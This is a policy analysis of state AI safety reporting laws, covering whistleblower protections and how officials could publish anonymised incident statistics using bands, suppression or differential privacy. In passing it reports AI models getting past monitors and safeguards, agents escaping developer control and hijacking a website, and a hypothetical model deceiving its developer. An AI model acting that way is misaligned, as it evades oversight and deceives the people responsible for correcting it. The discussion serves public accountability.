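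An employee can use the AI law to check her company by warning the attorney general, which could have more effect because he can investigate and sue. But if he took no action, the public records exemption would probably keep the public from learning about the warning, and she would lose the law's protection if she told a journalist that he had ignored it.

AI company employees who can't disclose confidential results can still speak in general terms. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, CBS News reported. He gave his view of the danger without publishing a test result. Warnings like this attract attention, but outsiders can't check them.

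A scientist at CAISI might have more legal protection for talking to a journalist than an employee of the company whose model she tested. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically bars its release. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some overnight flights during a hijacking alert. His agency fired him for revealing sensitive security information, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because only an agency regulation, not a statute, specifically prohibited the disclosure.

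A CAISI scientist who revealed an unclassified threshold statement could make the same argument, as long as the statement contained no trade secrets. If her managers had classified it, that protection would no longer cover telling the press. Even where the law protects them, officials may be afraid to speak. The two former officials who described CAISI's informal reporting to the White House asked the Associated Press not to name them because they feared repercussions for staff still working there.

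## How much can aggregate public statistics tell?

Officials can tell the public something about confidential reports without releasing any of them by publishing *aggregate statistics*, totals that don't name any developer or describe any single report. California, New York and Illinois require their agencies to compile such totals for critical safety incidents, but none requires a count of internal-use risk summaries, the filings closest to capability reports.

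### What the states must count

| Who reports | First report | What it covers | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cal OES | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents that it has reviewed | Legislature and governor |
| California's attorney general | 1 January 2027 | Employee reports that he has reviewed | Legislature and governor |
| New York's AI office | From 1 January 2028 | Incidents that it has reviewed, suggested changes to the law, and anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of one committee in each house |
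| Illinois's emergency agency | By 1 January 2029 | Much the same as New York's | Legislature and governor |

The California Legislature requires "anonymized and aggregated information". Officials must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law bars them from including. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets the same limits, as does Illinois.

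California keeps an online register of the reports that agencies owe the legislature. The entries for Cal OES (the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) and the attorney general (the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) both give 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Neither entry showed a filed report in August 2026, and none appears to have come out since. The law requires both offices to send their reports to elected officials but doesn't expressly require them to publish the reports. Still, the public should be able to read the reports, because the register has a column for web links and the special records exemption covers the filings rather than the totals.

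The attorney general's report must also protect the employees who came forward. That could be difficult if the report mentions one complaint about biological testing and only three people at the company do that work. The report will leave out anyone who complained only to a manager or a federal agency. Neither New York nor Illinois requires a similar report.

Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public. A security researcher's report will therefore not affect the total if nobody at the agency reads it.

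The larger omission is the internal-use summaries. Suppose five developers each tell Cal OES in the same year that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. If nobody has used those models to cause harm, the agency could truthfully report that it had reviewed no critical safety incidents.

### What a count of zero would mean

A count of zero is quite possible, because most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and even the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to the same article, the law didn't cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

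Companies count far more events as incidents than the legal definition covers. In September 2026, Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models got past monitors and safeguards. Most came from internal safety tests, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from most of them. OpenAI had described six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" that month, and it later admitted to California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Under the narrower legal definition, California's first official total could still correctly be zero.

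A reader could infer from that zero only that Cal OES had not reviewed an incident that met the definition. A developer might have failed to report one, or reported it too late in the year for Cal OES to have reviewed it. If California lets developers report under a federal rule instead, the state might never hear of some incidents. Silence from companies is weak evidence too. In July 2026 KQED named Meta among the developers that had disclosed no escapes by their models, and warned that this didn't mean none had happened. By early September, Meta had disclosed some unauthorised access of its own.

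At the hearing in August where Cal OES testified, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. A count of zero incidents wouldn't resolve this, because it could occur whether every developer complied or none did. The count would be more useful to check against the news. If a court found that an AI agent had killed someone in 2026 and the report for that year listed no incidents, either the developer had not reported the death or officials had decided that it didn't count as an incident.

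Later totals may be hard to compare with the first. In November the Governor of California released recommendations that include wider incident reporting. If legislators adopt them, the count could jump from zero to several dozen in a year even if AI became no more dangerous. Cal OES could avoid confusion by publishing totals under both the old and new definitions for the first year or two after the change.

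*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators regulate neither too early nor too late. They would learn very little from a series of zero counts followed by a change in the definition of what is counted.

### Why anonymity is hard with five developers

When a total is above zero, officials have to consider what readers can work out from it. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model. New York and the Illinois General Assembly will each require officials to publish a list of registered large developers, so readers will know roughly how many companies a total covers.

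Suppose there are five developers, called Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. Alder has five critical safety incidents in a year, Birch and Cedar have one each, and Dogwood and Elm have none. The state publishes only the total, which is seven.

There are 330 ways to divide seven incidents among five companies, so the total alone reveals little about any of them. But Alder has announced that it had five. Anyone can subtract those and learn that the other four companies had two between them, which leaves ten possible divisions. Each of those four can also subtract its own count to narrow the possibilities further.

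| Who is working it out | Its own incidents | What it can deduce | Possible divisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public, or Alder | Already counted | The other four had two between them | 10 |
| Birch | 1 | Exactly one incident happened at Cedar, Dogwood or Elm | 3 |
| Cedar | 1 | Exactly one incident happened at Birch, Dogwood or Elm | 3 |
| Dogwood | 0 | Birch, Cedar and Elm had two between them | 6 |
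| Elm | 0 | Birch, Cedar and Dogwood had two between them | 6 |

Now suppose Birch announces its incident because a customer asks. Cedar can subtract Alder's five incidents, Birch's one and its own one from the total, which leaves zero. It now knows that Dogwood and Elm had no incidents, although neither has told anyone.

Extra detail makes this easier. The state might also reveal that six of the seven incidents caused deaths and that in the other a model deceived its own developer without hurting anyone. Alder has said that all five of its incidents caused deaths, and Birch knows that its own did too. Birch could then work out that the deceptive model belongs to one of only three rivals.

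It is less clear how much harm this does. People would probably already have read about an incident that killed someone. Only Cedar and the state might know about the deception, but knowing that it occurred wouldn't help Birch copy Cedar's product or attack its computers. The main danger is to Cedar's reputation, which isn't among the interests that officials must protect when they write the report. But the law separately requires the information to be "anonymized" and doesn't define the word. A cautious official could decide that no figure about five companies is anonymous, and send the legislature almost nothing.

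### Four ways to blur the numbers

Statistical agencies have standard methods for publishing small numbers, and Cal OES could borrow them.

The simplest method is *suppression*, which means leaving out small counts. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, doesn't let researchers publish counts from 1 to 10. Under that rule, the state couldn't publish even its total of seven. A rule that hid only counts below five would allow the total, but everyone could still subtract Alder's incidents from it. Hiding one count also often means hiding others. If the state published the total of seven and the six fatal incidents but hid the single deception, readers could work out the missing number, so the state would have to hide the six as well.

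Officials could instead publish a *band*, such as "5 to 9 incidents". After subtracting Alder's five, the public would know only that the other four companies had between zero and four incidents in total. That leaves 70 possible divisions instead of ten, and Birch could no longer tell whether any of its three other rivals had an incident. But a band would hide a rise from five incidents to nine, and would make a rise from nine to ten look like a big change.

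A third method is to merge years. If the next two years brought four incidents and then ten, the state could publish a total of 21 for all three years. Readers who subtracted Alder's five would know that 16 other incidents had happened, but not when, and some of those might be Alder's too. The periods must not overlap, because a reader could compare totals from successive years and find the difference between the newest year and the one that had dropped out. California's law requires a report every year, so Cal OES could publish the total annually and the breakdown by type every third year, though by then developers would probably have replaced the models involved.

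The fourth method is to add random noise to the total before publishing it. *Differential privacy*, a mathematical approach that Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, shows how much noise is enough. The state draws a number from a *Laplace distribution*, which is centred on zero and produces small errors more often than large ones, and adds it to the true count. The spread of the noise depends on a scale:

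scale = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most the secret could change the total, and ε is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error, is the scale times the square root of two.

Suppose the state sets ε at 1 and wants to hide whether any single incident happened. One incident changes the total by one, so Δ is 1 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4. The published total would be within two of the true total about 86% of the time. Any published figure would be at most 2.7 times as likely with the incident as without it, so a reader couldn't conclude much about whether the incident happened.

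Hiding all of a company's incidents takes much more noise. If a developer could have up to five incidents, Δ is 5 and the standard deviation is about 7, as large as the total. The state would publish a figure below zero or above 14 roughly a quarter of the time, and such a figure would be useless to a legislator.

In this example the smaller amount of noise would be enough, since Alder has already announced its incidents and no other company had more than one. But the state has to choose the amount before seeing the counts, because a choice based on the counts could reveal something about them.

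Collecting more incidents wouldn't solve the problem, because with so few companies, each one's share is too large to hide. Suppose the state counted minor incidents too and received 20,000 reports, half of them from one developer. The noise needed to hide a single incident would hardly affect the total, but hiding everything about that developer would take noise with a standard deviation of about 14,000.

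Noise would also be hard to defend in public. A state with no incidents might have to report six, and people would reasonably object. Bands look like the best of the four methods for yearly totals, because they are easy to understand and always true. Zero should have its own band, so that readers can tell a year with no incidents from a year with a few.

### How companies report national security demands

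American technology companies already use bands to report how often federal investigators demand customers' data for national security purposes. These demands are more secret than AI incidents, and investigators usually forbid the company to discuss them. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, companies can publish roughly how many they receive, either separately by type in bands of 1,000 or 500, or as a combined total in narrower bands. The narrowest bands, of 100, cover a full year, and the company must wait at least another year before publishing the figure.

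All these scales start at zero, so a company that has received no demands can't say so. Apple, for example, reported between 0 and 249 national security orders for the first half of 2013, under an earlier agreement between the industry and the Justice Department. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023 after reading classified evidence about what adversaries could learn from the numbers, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

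These bands name the company but give only a range for the number of demands it received, so readers can learn about Apple without subtracting anything. The AI laws instead provide for an exact total without company names.

AI incidents would need much narrower bands, since a scale that began with 0 to 99 would put every developer in the lowest band. There is also less reason to hide a zero, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a developer had no incidents, whereas a spy who learned that the government had never demanded data from a particular service might switch to it. A suitable scale might be 0, 1 to 4, 5 to 9, and 10 or more. Alder would then report 5 to 9, Birch and Cedar 1 to 4, and Dogwood and Elm 0.

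The public would learn more from named bands than from the total of seven. Cal OES couldn't publish them because its report must be anonymized, but developers could publish their own, and Cal OES could check them against the incident reports it would hold. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could easily check whether the six cases it described in September were a fair sample.

### Better things to count

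Even an accurate count of incidents would give the public little information about what AI models can do or whether officials are paying attention. Other statistics could be more informative, with less risk of exposing a developer.

| Statistic | What the public would learn | Risk of exposing a developer's secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal-use summaries received, out of those due | Whether developers are filing | Low |
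| Danger thresholds that developers report crossing, by type of risk | Which dangerous capabilities now exist | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Days from discovering an incident to reporting it | Whether warnings arrive on time | Low, if the state uses broad categories |
| Redactions in published documents, by ground | What developers say they are protecting | None |
| Records requests refused | How often people ask for filings and don't get them | None |
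| Filings that led officials to ask questions or warn another agency | Whether officials act on what they read | Low |

The count of summaries would be the easiest statistic to produce. Cal OES receives both incident reports and internal-use summaries through the same portal. If all five developers file quarterly, the state should receive 20 summaries a year. If the state reported receiving "18 of 20", Birch, having filed all four of its own, would know that at least one rival had missed a deadline. There is no good reason to protect the rival from that. The figure would also answer much of Bauer-Kahan's question.

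Officials would have to decide what counts as "due", because California lets developers choose another reasonable schedule and requires a summary only of "any assessment" they do. A developer that assessed nothing for six months could argue that it had nothing to file. The state could separately publish the number of quarters without an assessment, which might worry readers more than late filings.

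The public would learn the most about what capability reports contain from a count of thresholds crossed. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and how they had responded. For released models, the state could simply compile the results from developers' transparency reports.

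Statistics about unreleased models are harder to publish without exposing individual developers. Suppose three of the five developers have publicly said that one of their models crossed a biological threshold, and the state then reports a total of four. Anyone could infer that one of the other two had an unreleased model with that capability. The state could reveal less by reporting only that "at least one" unreleased model had crossed the threshold. Public health officials would still get the warning, and attackers would learn little. Rivals might guess which company it was, but they would have had suspicions anyway.

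This statistic also depends on thresholds that developers set themselves. A cautious company with a low threshold would add to the count sooner than a careless one with an equally dangerous model, and a developer could keep its models out of the count by raising its threshold. The state would therefore need to publish how many thresholds developers had changed during the year. It would also have to ask developers directly about crossings, because the law doesn't require an internal-use summary to mention them.

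Cal OES could measure reporting delays if it added a question about the date of discovery to its form. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, but its law requires the form to ask only for the date of the incident itself. If an agent caused harm in March and its developer discovered it in June, the state couldn't tell from the required answers whether a report in late June was on time. With only seven incidents, an exact median would be one company's actual delay, so it would be safer to publish whether all, most or few of the reports met the deadline. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours, so the states shouldn't combine their figures.

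Anyone could count redactions today, as METR did for one of Anthropic's voluntary reports. An official count across all developers would show whether they redacted mostly on commercial or security grounds. But it wouldn't include anything a developer had left out, so someone would also have to check which required topics each document covered.

The number of refused requests would be a weak measure of secrecy. Cal OES can refuse every request for the exempt filings, so the number would mostly reflect how many people had asked. The statistics would be more informative if they separately counted refusals of records that officials wrote themselves, such as emails about what to do with a filing, because the agency has to justify withholding those.

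The last statistic in the table concerns the officials rather than the developers. If Cal OES received 20 summaries and asked no questions about them, legislators might wonder whether anyone was reading them. A high number wouldn't prove that officials had asked good questions, but zero questions would be much easier to interpret than zero incidents.

None of this seems to need a new law. New York and Illinois expressly let their agencies add information they consider relevant to frontier model safety. California's law has no such clause, but it doesn't forbid Cal OES from publishing other figures. The law limits who may read the internal-use summaries, but that doesn't obviously prevent the agency from counting them. If Cal OES doesn't publish the number of summaries, a journalist could request the filing dates and count them.
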